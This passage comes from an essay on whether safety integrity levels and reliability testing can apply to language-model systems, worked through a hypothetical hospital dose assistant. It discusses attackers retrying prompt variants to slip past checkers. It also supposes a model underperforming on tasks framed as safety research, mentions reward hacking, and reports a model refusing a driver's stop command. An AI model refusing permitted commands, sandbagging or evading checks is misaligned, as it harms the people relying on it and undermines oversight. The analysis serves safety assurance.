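Moving from 80 to 90 percent halves the testing needed, so the hospital would have to justify that number carefully. Littlewood and Strigini made the same objection in 1993. In their example, an engineer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will typically run for a million hours must already believe this almost as strongly before the test begins.

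Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extends the conservative method to estimate the worst-case chance that software will keep running without failure. These methods make better use of limited evidence, but they can't make up for missing evidence.

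### What 49 correct answers out of 50 can show

Impressive test results often provide little evidence about rare errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, which puts the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its error rate at about 9 percent. Opus 5.5 solved 46, for an upper bound of about 17 percent.

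So the best result barely supports an error rate below one in ten, the weakest requirement on the SIL scale. GPT-6 Astra may be far more reliable than that, but 50 problems are too few to show it. The bound also applies only to questions like those Chandra and colleagues chose, which had definite answers and known solution methods. They ran each agent through the full set only once. GPT-6 Astra missed one problem, an unusual puzzle that none of the five agents solved.

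Judging the answers was also difficult. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several more problems, but the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and once these were corrected, the model's answers were right. If experts check only the disagreements, however, a wrong answer that matches a wrong solution still counts as correct.

An AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah is a more consequential example. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that patients pay $4 to renew any of about 190 medicines through the company Doctronic. The company's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone unless its rules require it to call a clinician. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it would review a random 10 percent of later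 renewals.

If the doctors found no harmful errors in the first 250 requests, the upper bound for that group of medicines would be 1.2 percent, or one in 83. If they still found none after all 1,250, it would be about one in 417. If Utah wanted the hospital's standard of one in 10,000, the doctors would have to review another 28,750 renewals in each group. At a 10 percent sampling rate, that would take 287,500 renewals per group. Healthesystems describes the first stage as 250 patients in total, which would leave even less evidence about each group.

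The actual numbers are much smaller. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and that the AI completed fewer than 600. The company says there were no adverse events. Even if every adverse event would have been detected, fewer than 600 renewals are too few to rule out a rate of one in 200. The state's medical board had urged that the pilot be suspended, but in April the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. Any safety record from that period is therefore evidence about the AI and the doctor together, not the AI alone.

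The published agreement rates don't measure the rate of harm, because a doctor can disagree with a harmless recommendation or approve a dangerous one. The company reported 99.2 percent agreement in January and has since reported 97 percent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. To estimate the rate of harm, the reviewers would have to record separately which renewals could have hurt someone.

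### Conditions for a valid test

The rule of three is valid only if the test resembles later use. Ladkin and Littlewood say the mix of inputs must be identical, not just similar. They give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a certain combination of inputs. If that combination never occurs in the test but sometimes occurs in use, the software will keep failing even though the two sets of inputs are otherwise the same.

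The outputs must also be independent. A test of 30,000 dose suggestions might use 300 patient records, each in 100 slightly different wordings. If the model gets either every version of a record right or every version wrong, the test has only 300 independent cases, and the upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

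Ladkin and Littlewood's version of the calculation requires software that always gives the same output for the same input and keeps nothing from earlier runs. Language models usually vary their output for the same input, but this matters little if the random draws are independent, because each output still has some chance of failure that a test can estimate. Memory is a bigger problem, because an assistant that reads its own earlier suggestions can repeat one mistake for days. The hospital should therefore count the patient's whole stay as one trial.

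Finally, whoever judges the outputs must notice every failure. The doctors who reviewed draft replies missed two thirds of the faulty ones. If the hospital's judges did the same, the true rate of harmful errors could be three times the bound they calculated, and the hospital would need to test 90,000 suggestions instead of 30,000 to show that it had met the target. Planting errors in the test sample would show what share the judges miss, and so how much to adjust the result.

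### Patients unlike those in the test

Even a small change in the mix of patients can matter. Suppose that the assistant and its checks make one harmful error in 50,000 suggestions for most patients, but one in 500 for patients with severe kidney impairment, who make up 1 percent of the test:

0.99 × 1/50,000 + 0.01 × 1/500 = about 1/25,000

The hospital meets its target comfortably. It then opens a kidney unit, and these patients rise to 10 percent of the total:

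0.9 × 1/50,000 + 0.1 × 1/500 = about 1/4,600

The system now misses the target, although neither the model nor the check has changed. Testing the two groups separately would have revealed the problem, but showing an error rate below one in 10,000 for both would require testing 30,000 suggestions from each.

Lohn (2020) tested five image-recognition networks on inputs outside the training distribution, meaning inputs unlike the examples the networks learned from. Lohn blurred, darkened, covered and otherwise altered 1,000 photographs in ten ways, at ten strengths each. Accuracy mostly fell gradually as the alterations got stronger, but the pattern depended on the network and the alteration. For example, many small patches, like falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering about the same area.

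Lohn also discusses a speech recognition system that got about 3 percent of words wrong on one set of clear recordings of people reading aloud. Its error rate rose to 8 percent for American and Canadian accents and 23 percent for Indian accents, on which human listeners did about as badly. In real background noise, it got 22 percent of words wrong, compared with 12 percent for people.

Lohn concludes that AI is less brittle than its reputation suggests, but a gradual fall in accuracy can still greatly increase the risk of harm. In the hospital example, the share of suggestions without a harmful error is 99.998 percent for most patients and 99.8 percent for those with kidney impairment. The drop would be almost invisible on a graph of accuracy, yet the harmful error rate is 100 times higher. Text also can't be degraded gradually the way an image can be blurred, because one added "not" can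 reverse the meaning of a record.

Lohn proposes a new kind of integrity level for unfamiliar inputs. A certifier would sort inputs by how far they are from the training data, perhaps only in rough steps from "near" to "very far", then estimate how often each category will occur and set a tolerable failure rate for it. The hospital could do this with groups of patients, but it would first have to know which patients are far from the training data, and a supplier might not disclose what that data contains.

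### What a model update does to the evidence

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even trying to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a system. To be confident in the new version, engineers have to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. If the hospital's supplier updates the model every month, each new version will arrive just as the hospital finishes collecting 30,000 suggestions from the previous one.

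A supplier might reply that its previous updates were all fine. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of argument. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody has any other information about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After five good updates, the probability that the sixth meets the target is 6/7, or about 86 percent. The one in seven chance that it doesn't is far too high to skip testing.

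The hospital can reuse much of its earlier work on doses. It can run the new model on the same 30,000 patient records and have a program compare its doses with the old model's. If the doses match in 29,000 cases, pharmacists need to review only the other 1,000, because they have already judged the rest. At five minutes each, that takes 83 hours instead of 2,500. The records must still represent current patients, and the supplier must not have used them to tune the new model. This approach would save little time on replies to patients, because a new model would word nearly all of them differently.

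Keeping the check unchanged also preserves some evidence, but only about the kinds of error it has already encountered, as the chemistry checker's trouble with subscripts showed. The hospital should therefore stay on one version for as long as the supplier allows, and its contract should require notice of any change.

### Sending doubtful outputs to a person

If the hospital can't show that every output is safe enough, it can release only those that look safe and send the rest to a pharmacist. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing the cutoff, using a score for how doubtful each output is, a set of outputs that people have already judged, and a limit on the average loss.

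Suppose that a checker scores each dose suggestion from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more doubt. Suggestions at or above a threshold go to a pharmacist. The loss is 1 if a harmful suggestion goes out without review and 0 otherwise. The hospital has 999 judged suggestions, 20 of them harmful, and wants an average loss of at most 1 percent. For each threshold, it calculates:

(harmful suggestions released + 1) / (number of judged suggestions + 1)

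The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next suggestion, which nobody has judged yet, is harmful and goes out.

| Threshold | Sent to a pharmacist | Harmful suggestions released | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 14 | 1.5% |
| 60 | 90 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 40 | 200 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 450 | 1 | 0.2% |

The hospital chooses 60, the highest threshold that stays within the limit. The method works even with a poor checker, but the pharmacist would then have to review more suggestions.

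The expected loss on the next suggestion is guaranteed to be at most 1 percent, provided that the judged suggestions and the new one are exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, as if they had been shuffled together. A new model or a new kidney unit would break that condition.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is weaker than an integrity target. It holds only on average across all the sets of judged suggestions the hospital might have drawn, so an unlucky set can lead to a threshold that releases too many errors. If the hospital wanted 95 percent confidence that its own threshold kept the rate below 1 percent, it could allow only 4 released errors among its 999 suggestions. It would need a threshold of 40, and the pharmacist would review 200 suggestions instead of 90.

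The guarantee is also an average over patients. An overall error rate of 1 percent could mean almost no errors for most patients but many for those with kidney impairment. The hospital could set a separate threshold for each group, but it would need enough judged examples from each.

The calculation also counts every reviewed suggestion as safe. At a threshold of 60, 11 of the 20 harmful suggestions go to the pharmacist. If the pharmacist missed two thirds of those 11, about 7 would get through in addition to the 9 already released, and the loss would be about 1.6 percent.

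For a limit of one in 10,000, the hospital would need at least 9,999 judged suggestions, with none of the harmful ones released. That is about a third of what the rule of three requires, because a guarantee that holds on average needs less evidence than one with 95 percent confidence. Conformal risk control is therefore a good way to allocate a pharmacist's time, but the hospital shouldn't present the resulting limit as an integrity level.

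### Voice commands for a car

Sending doubtful cases to a person works only if there is time. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines language models that turn a driver's spoken commands into actions by the car.

They set out a safety argument, a diagram that divides a claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. The main claim is about the safety of a feature that a language model controls in a particular vehicle. They concentrate on one hazardous event, delayed steering, and two possible causes. The model may take too long, or it may not do what the driver intends, which they treat as a problem of value alignment. For the second cause, the carmaker would need evidence that it had chosen a suitable model, evaluated it for this use and put safeguards around it.

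Feakins and colleagues say several parts of the argument are incomplete. They say it is unclear how a safety monitor would work, and that the automotive standard on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, has only a few short sections on value alignment. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model also has little control over its training and little access to its technical details, so it can't collect the evidence it would expect from its own developers.

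To test the argument, they ran an existing open-source system called Talk2Drive. One program transcribes the driver's speech, a language model interprets it, and the system selects a script that would operate the car. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking:

| Model | Average time from speech to action | Longest time | Agreement with simple keyword rules |
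|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | At least 17.5 seconds | 105 seconds | 19 of 30 |

A car at 100 km/h travels 86 metres in 3.1 seconds and nearly 3 kilometres in 105 seconds. The longest time matters most for safety, because a correct steering command that arrives too late is still a failure.

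The agreement figures measure how often the models chose the same action as the keyword rules, not how often that action was correct. When the driver said "Please speed up", the rules and all four models chose to move into the left lane, which counted as agreement even though simply speeding up might have been better. Feakins and colleagues say that a disagreement could mean either that the model understood the command better than the rules did or that it chose something unsafe. Calculating an error rate from these results would require a reliable way to judge correctness.

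When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist with that request. When the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, the speech program transcribed nothing, and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a move to the left. A simple external check that blocks any action when the transcript is empty could prevent the second failure. Blocking actions wouldn't help with the first, because the danger is the missing stop command, so the car would need a way to recognise "stop" without the language model.

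Feakins and colleagues say they wanted to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do, and 30 commands are enough for that. If a model failed on only one command in 10,000, the chance of seeing any failure in 30 would be 0.3 percent, so a single refusal to stop is strong evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't meet such a target in this system. The three newer models all stopped when asked, but even 30 commands without a failure would leave an upper bound of about 10 percent on the failure rate.

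## Which assumptions of the standards language models break

A hospital that sampled 30,000 dose suggestions without finding a harmful error would still have trouble showing that its assistant meets IEC 61508, because the standard is based on assumptions about software that aren't true of a language model. ISO and IEC considered this problem for AI in general in technical report TR 5469, which sets no requirements but includes a scheme for deciding how far the existing standards apply to a particular use of AI.

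### Usage levels and technology classes

The scheme combines two ratings. The usage level describes what the AI has to do with a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A language model alone decides which orders to block |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A model looks for signs that the dose check is faulty |
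| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A model helps to write the program that blocks orders |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that can't decide automatically | A model helps to write a program that shows pharmacists a warning |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A model suggests doses, so its errors determine how often the dose check has to act |
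| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model writes the canteen menu on a separate computer |

The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the AI. Class I covers AI that they can develop and review under existing standards. Class II covers AI that they can assure only by adding other methods to those standards. For class III, no known methods are sufficient. One product can contain several classes. For example, the code libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

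| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Add requirements suited to the usage level | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| Level D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

Level D allows every class because AI at that level can't affect safety. It is also the only level that allows the AI to keep learning while in use.

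The hospital's assistant matches the example of level C in TR 5469, which is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The hospital could argue for level D because the dose check carries the safety requirement, but to make a good case it would probably need the 99.99 percent coverage that would make the model's error rate irrelevant. If the model is class III, level D is the only option the table allows.

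### Is a language model class II or class III?

Bloomfield and Rushby's work supports class III. They say that engineers can't currently understand in any detail how a learned model works and so have to treat it as a black box. Engineers can test the model at random or have people try to provoke failures, but these methods give very low confidence.

European railway experts are similarly cautious. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* presents their April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. The draft lists four problems with machine learning: ensuring that the training data is complete, verifying the trained software, confirming that it has learned the right function, and resisting attacks. The drafters aren't confident that any technique, existing or in development, can solve them.

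The argument for class II is that the additional methods only have to reduce the risk enough, which doesn't require a full understanding of the model. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes several measurements for AI agents, including how often they take unsafe actions, whether they wait for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt them. These could serve as evidence in a functional safety analysis, and might be enough for a hospital that needed a modest reduction in risk.

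A language model's class probably depends on its use. According to TR 5469, the additional methods work better for some applications and usage levels than for others. A model that copies the drug and dose from a prescription into a form, where a program can compare them with the original, could reasonably be class II. The same model would be class III if it alone decided whether a patient's chest pain was an emergency. If models are classified by use, a company could declare its model class II as soon as it had chosen some tests, so someone outside the project should judge whether the tests are adequate.

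### A specification written in advance

Developers of conventional safety software start from a written specification and divide it into smaller requirements. Reviewers can then trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves. Without a specification, they would have nothing to verify the code against.

In machine learning, developers choose training data and a way to score errors, and training produces the behaviour. The data replace the specification, so a reviewer has no separate statements to trace.

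Bloomfield and Rushby divide conventional safety engineering into eight steps. Machine learning makes two of them difficult, specifying how the system works and verifying that it works that way. A general-purpose model also makes the first five difficult, including describing the system's environment and finding its hazards, because the developer doesn't know where people will use the model. That work falls to whoever builds the application, in this case the hospital or its supplier.

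Part of this problem is unavoidable. The railway amendment points out that machine learning is useful where people can't fully specify what they want. A hospital that could define the right reply to every possible message wouldn't need a language model to write its replies.

But a check can be easier to specify than the output. The hospital can't define the ideal dose for every patient, but it can require each suggestion to use a kidney result from the past 48 hours and to stay within the limit for that result. It can also require replies to tell patients with emergency symptoms to get help immediately. This requirement is useful, but it doesn't define which descriptions count as emergency symptoms.

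### Safeguards that engineers can verify separately

Engineers normally assign one or more safeguards to each hazard, and design the safeguards not to interfere with each other so that each can be tested alone. This stops working if developers address hazards by adding examples to a model's training data. TR 5469 explains that developers can't isolate the effect of the new examples, and that examples meant for one hazard can affect how the model handles another. For example, training a model to suggest smaller doses for patients with kidney impairment might also lead it to suggest doses that are too small for other patients.

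This greatly increases the testing. If a supplier adds 20 separate safeguards, it needs 20 tests. If each safeguard changes the whole model, the supplier has to repeat all the earlier tests every time:

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 20 = 210 tests

The hospital can avoid this by keeping its safeguards outside the model, as it does with the dose check and the search for emergency symptoms. Bloomfield and Rushby found that the company and government AI safety frameworks they examined relied instead on adjusting the model, an approach the two compare to a fox guarding the henhouse.

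External safeguards can still conflict. Suppose one rule holds every order until the dose check finishes, and another releases urgent orders after five minutes. If the check takes longer than that, the second rule could release an urgent order unchecked. But an engineer can find this conflict by reading the two rules, which isn't possible with two sets of training examples.

### Test coverage tied to the program's structure

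DO-178C's coverage rules, such as requiring tests to execute every statement, work because a conventional program's structure partly reflects the structure of the problem. For example, a dosing program might have a separate branch for patients with kidney impairment, and a coverage tool would show if no test had reached it.

A language model has no such branch. Its code mostly multiplies and adds billions of learned numbers, and much the same code runs whatever the prompt. A single question about the weather might therefore execute nearly every statement without giving any evidence about how the model handles doses.

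The hospital can measure coverage of situations instead. If it distinguishes 10 groups of drugs, 5 levels of kidney function, 4 age groups and 3 degrees of completeness in the patient's record, the number of combinations is:

10 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 600

Testing every combination would cover some cases that a random sample might miss. But if nobody thought to include pregnancy, the hospital could test all 600 combinations without testing a single pregnant patient. One test per combination also gives little information about the error rate within it. The usual coverage rules still work for the dose check, because that is ordinary code.

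### Random and systematic failure

Engineers use duplication against random failures and careful development against systematic ones. A second identical valve helps if the first one sticks, but a second copy of a faulty program makes the same mistake as the first.

A language model's errors resemble both random and systematic failures. IEC describes a systematic failure as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", but a flaw in a model's training might lead to the wrong dose in only one run in ten on the same patient record. The supplier also can't correct the flaw by editing a line of code.

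Aviation's standards bodies describe AI in two ways. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European working group on AI in aviation, refers to AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". The group is writing a standard with SAE International, an engineering standards organisation. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on the draft, treats a finished model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These descriptions are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets an agreed error threshold, but not if it means that the model never gives a wrong answer.

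The hospital can partly separate the two kinds of failure by running each test several times. Suppose that the model always gets 1 percent of patient records wrong, and gets another 10 percent of records wrong one time in ten:

0.01 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 2 percent errors

If the hospital runs each record three times and takes the majority answer, the second group produces an error only when at least two of the three runs are wrong. The chance of that is 2.8 percent:

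0.01 + 0.10 × 0.028 = 1.28 percent errors

More runs would bring the total close to 1 percent but not below it. Repetition removes most of the errors that behave randomly, and the rest need a different kind of check, such as recalculating from the laboratory's data.

### A safe state

Withholding a dose suggestion is a safe state, but refusing to answer someone who urgently needs advice is not.

In that situation, false alarms can do more harm than missed errors. Suppose again that one message in 200 describes an emergency and that the model answers one emergency in 50 wrongly. A checker catches 90 percent of the wrong replies but also blocks 5 percent of the right ones:

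wrong replies that get through: 1/200 × 1/50 × 0.1 = 1 message in 100,000

right replies that the checker blocks: 1/200 × 49/50 × 0.05 = about 1 message in 4,100

If nobody deals with the blocked messages quickly, about 24 times as many emergency patients go without advice as receive wrong advice. A stricter checker could make this worse. The hospital should therefore count leaving an emergency patient without advice as a dangerous failure.

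The automatic advice to call an ambulance is a better fallback, although an ambulance will sometimes go to a patient who doesn't need it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe systems that fail into a "safe or minimum loss state" and then recover. Minimum loss is the more realistic aim when every option could cause some harm.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also be dangerous. Suppose an agent cancels a patient's old blood thinner and a monitor stops the agent before it orders the new one. Every check has worked, but the patient is getting no blood thinner. The ordering system could prevent this by accepting the cancellation and the new order only as a pair. The hospital would have to look for similar problems in every task the agent performs, because no single way of stopping the agent is always safe.

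### Harm as injury or damage

The IEC's definition of harm covers only injury and damage, and hospitals and regulators have long experience of deciding how much risk of injury to tolerate. But wrong text can also reveal private information, lead to unfair treatment or cause distress. A hospital that sends a patient's HIV result to the wrong person may do serious harm without causing any physical injury.

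TR 5469 includes a broader definition of risk, which covers any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, but uses only the narrower one. Otten and colleagues' framework for engineering companies extends the idea of safety to "informational reliability and decision integrity".

A hospital could do the same by adding severity scales. On a privacy scale, a routine test result that reaches the wrong nurse might be S1, and an HIV result that reaches the patient's employer might be S3. The hospital would rate each kind of harm separately and give the output class the highest resulting level, so it wouldn't have to decide how many embarrassing disclosures are as bad as one overdose.

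It would still have to decide how many disclosures are tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a social and political question, and the answers vary widely even for deaths. They say people have judged deaths caused by self-driving cars 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. There is no comparable figure for distress caused by a chatbot.

Some harms build up over many outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby mention declining trust in institutions and long-term changes in how people think. If patients gradually stop reading replies because so many are bland, no single reply is a hazardous event that an analyst could list in a table. Integrity levels don't help here, so the hospital would need another method, such as regular patient surveys.

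### Attackers choose the inputs

When engineers estimate how often a safety function will have to act, they usually assume that demands arise by chance. For example, the pressure in a gas vessel doesn't rise because somebody has found a weakness in the shut-off. But people who write to a language model, or who write documents it will later read, can look for its weaknesses.

*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) defines security as preventing system failures caused by adversaries, and safety as preventing those with other causes, such as accidents and design flaws. It argues that safety now depends more than ever on good security.

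Suppose that a checker misses one harmful output in 200. If an attacker can try 500 different versions, and each has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ = 92 percent

Once an attacker finds a version of an attack that works, they can reuse it and share it. A coverage of 99.5 percent measured on accidental errors is therefore a poor guide to how well a check stops attacks. Limiting the attacker to five attempts would reduce the probability that any of them succeeds to about 2.5 percent, if the attacker can't practise on another copy of the system.

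TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of malicious input. Some inputs break the software, for instance by overflowing its memory, and existing security standards such as IEC 62443 deal with these. Others leave the software running normally but make the model give a wrong answer, and the existing standards aren't enough for these. Attacks developed against one model often work on others. Several defences exist, but some fail in known cases.

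IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, also has four security levels. These depend on the attacker:

| Security level | Protection against | Possible example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | A nurse pastes the wrong document into a message |
| 2 | Deliberate misuse by simple means, with general skills and few resources | A patient copies a trick from the internet to get stronger painkillers |
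| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with specialist skills and moderate resources | A criminal group has studied the hospital's software |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with specialist skills and extensive resources | A foreign intelligence service targets the hospital |

The hospital could give each output class both a security level and an integrity level. Replies might need a higher security level than leaflets, because any patient can write to the assistant but only staff can choose a leaflet. One difficulty with using these levels for language models is that a level 3 attack can become a level 2 attack overnight. An expert may need weeks to find the attack, but anybody can copy the wording once it is public.

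Bloomfield and Rushby suggest borrowing the design basis threat from the nuclear industry, which means agreeing on the worst attack a system must withstand. For the hospital, the threat might be a patient who knows which model the assistant uses and can send 50 messages a day. The designers could test against that threat, but they would still need a plan for worse ones.

According to TR 5469, designers may sometimes omit protection against attacks that could harm only the attacker. That would be a poor rule for a hospital, because a patient who tricked the assistant into increasing their painkillers would be both attacker and victim, and the hospital would still have a duty to protect them.

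### When the failure rate depends on the task

A valve's chance of sticking may depend on temperature or wear, but not on why somebody wants to close it. Engineers can therefore use test results from one plant to estimate the failure rate in another if the physical conditions are similar.

A language model's performance may also depend on how the prompt presents the task. Suppose a model completes 16 percent of coding tasks presented as ordinary product development but only 10 percent of equally difficult tasks presented as safety research, and nothing in its answers reveals the difference.

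The two tests would then be equally difficult but give different failure rates. A test of the dose assistant could mislead in the same way if the prompts made it obvious that no real patient was involved.

The hospital could look for such a gap by giving the model the same cases under different descriptions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10 to 16 percent, it would need about 490 cases under each description. This method is impractical for rare errors, because detecting a rise from 1 to 1.6 errors in 10,000 would take more than 560,000 cases under each description.

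A checker that uses a language model could have the same problem. If both models did worse on a task for the same reason, their errors would have a common cause that separate wiring would not remove. A program that recalculates the dose gives the same result however somebody describes the task, which is another reason to use ordinary software for the most important checks.

The closest problem in TR 5469 is reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Its example is a camera rewarded for detecting people, which might follow the same people around to collect more rewards and miss something critical elsewhere. One remedy is to have an independent system verify the rewards. That can expose a false success, but it may not reveal that a model could have done better.

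### Where the new standards stand

ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440, a specification with requirements on the subjects that TR 5469 only describes. According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, the first part of TS 22440 covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that protect against AI, and AI that helps people develop safety functions. The second part contains guidance, as BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* explains, and the third contains examples. Voting on a committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The published scope for the first part covers AI technology in general and doesn't single out language models.

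In an October 2025 email, Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote that an engineer who used AI in a safety system today would have to justify the risk, but might one day have to explain after an accident why they hadn't used it (Kindermann, 2025, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*). He also wrote that the group wanted AI developers to adopt habits such as managing requirements, tracking versions and proving that a concept is valid.

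Carmakers already have a specification for safety-related AI in road vehicles, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), which concentrates on machine learning. A language model that operates a car could fall within its scope, but the specification doesn't cover particular AI methods in detail or give specific guidance on AI software tools. In February 2026, ISO marked it for revision. Work on a successor has only just started. ISO registered the project, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on 7 October, and the new document is meant to leave room for new AI methods.

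Aviation's draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is much narrower. SAE International and EUROCAE limited the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It probably won't cover language models, because they mostly learn by predicting text and developers usually tune them with reinforcement learning, which the two bodies have left for a later edition. The first edition also applies only up to software Level C, so developers can't use it where a failure could cause serious injuries. It leaves out security and human factors. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target date for publication has moved from June to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE.

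The railway amendment is the only one of the four that clearly discusses language models. iTeh Standards lists it for publication in April 2027. The drafters treat the models as tools for engineers, for example to write code or test cases, and add guidance but no new technical requirements. They advise railway companies to record the versions of cloud-based tools and consider keeping local copies, because a supplier could change or withdraw a tool that a company needs to reproduce its work.

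None of these documents specifies how often a dose suggestion may be wrong or which checks a reply needs. They all cover equipment, vehicles, aircraft or trains, so a hospital could use ideas from them but couldn't simply comply with them.

### Should assurance cases replace integrity levels?

If language models break so many of the assumptions behind integrity levels, engineers might do better to stop using integrity levels for them. The main alternative is an assurance case, called a safety case when it concerns safety. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting.

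British regulators have long relied on safety cases. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire, and how other industries followed after their own disasters. The regulator sets the goal, and the operator has to show how it will meet that goal. This suits fast-changing technology, because a detailed list of required techniques can soon be out of date.

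Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a strict form of assurance case called Assurance 2.0. Whoever writes the case must separate what they measured from what they want to conclude. For example, the hospital might find that its dose check caught all 750 planted errors, and want to conclude that the check catches at least 99.6 percent of real ones. It would have to justify that step by showing that the planted errors resemble real ones. Critics can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the argument. They might object that the planted errors were easier to detect than real ones, and the hospital would have to disprove this or openly accept the remaining risk.

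Habli and colleagues propose an argument with four parts. For the hospital, the first would cover whether safety comes at the expense of privacy, fairness or other values. The second would cover the whole system, including the dose check and the staff. The third would cover any model trained for one purpose, such as recognising emergencies, and the fourth would cover the underlying general-purpose model. Habli and colleagues say most safety cases for advanced AI have dealt only with the general-purpose model and its most dangerous capabilities, without reference to any particular use.

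Both groups still support grading. Bloomfield and Rushby use levels of criticality, and say that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones. Habli and colleagues say that a more critical, novel or uncertain system needs a more detailed argument. Their approach mainly challenges the idea that a developer can justify a level by completing a fixed list of tasks. That idea is weak for language models, because we learn almost nothing about them from several of the tasks, such as measuring code coverage.

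Assurance cases have serious weaknesses too. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who say there is no robust evidence that such cases work as a form of regulation. They can also become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan found. A company writing its own case will look for evidence in its favour, and a hospital may not have anyone qualified to challenge it. An inspector with a fixed list can at least see that a task is missing.

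Others would keep the levels and add to them. Otten and colleagues relate their ratings to the familiar ones for cars. The railway amendment's drafters say developers will still need the existing techniques, but will have to supplement and enhance them for machine learning. Aviation's draft standard, perhaps the most careful version of this approach, varies developers' tasks with the consequences of failure and adds new tasks for machine learning. It stops at Level C because its drafters don't yet trust the method for anything more dangerous.

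The two approaches work better together. The carmakers' specification has a chapter on assurance arguments, and its table of contents, published by ISO, lists a section on "the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments". The hospital could use the integrity level to decide how much evidence it needs and how independent the reviewer must be, then use an assurance case to explain why the evidence is enough. For a leaflet with 12 fixed warnings, the part of the case about the warnings might fit on one page, while the case for dose suggestions would be much longer.

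Keeping such a case up to date would be hard if the supplier kept changing the model. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, argues that certification based on documents can't keep up with weekly releases, and proposes attaching machine-readable safety claims to each component. A program then combines the claims and blocks any release that breaks the hospital's or company's policy. This would save a lot of work, but the rules for combining claims need as much scrutiny as the claims themselves. In one of Zhao's examples, two models score 0.8 and 0.6 for accuracy under attack, and a rule that Zhao calls conservative gives the pair 0.6. If the system needed both models to be right, the true figure could be as low as 0.4:

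0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4

The hospital might be unable to finish its assurance case for replies to patients. It could show that the assistant recognises common descriptions of an emergency, but it might have no convincing evidence that the assistant recognises unusual ones. An integrity level would indicate only that replies need strict checks, whereas the unfinished case would show which evidence is missing. The hospital could keep a clinician reading every patient's message until it had that evidence.

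## How AI companies and deployers grade checks today

AI companies already check some of their models' work more strictly than the rest, without using integrity levels. For agents, they mostly grade the next action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, by how much harm it could do and how hard it would be to undo.

### Actions that need a person's approval

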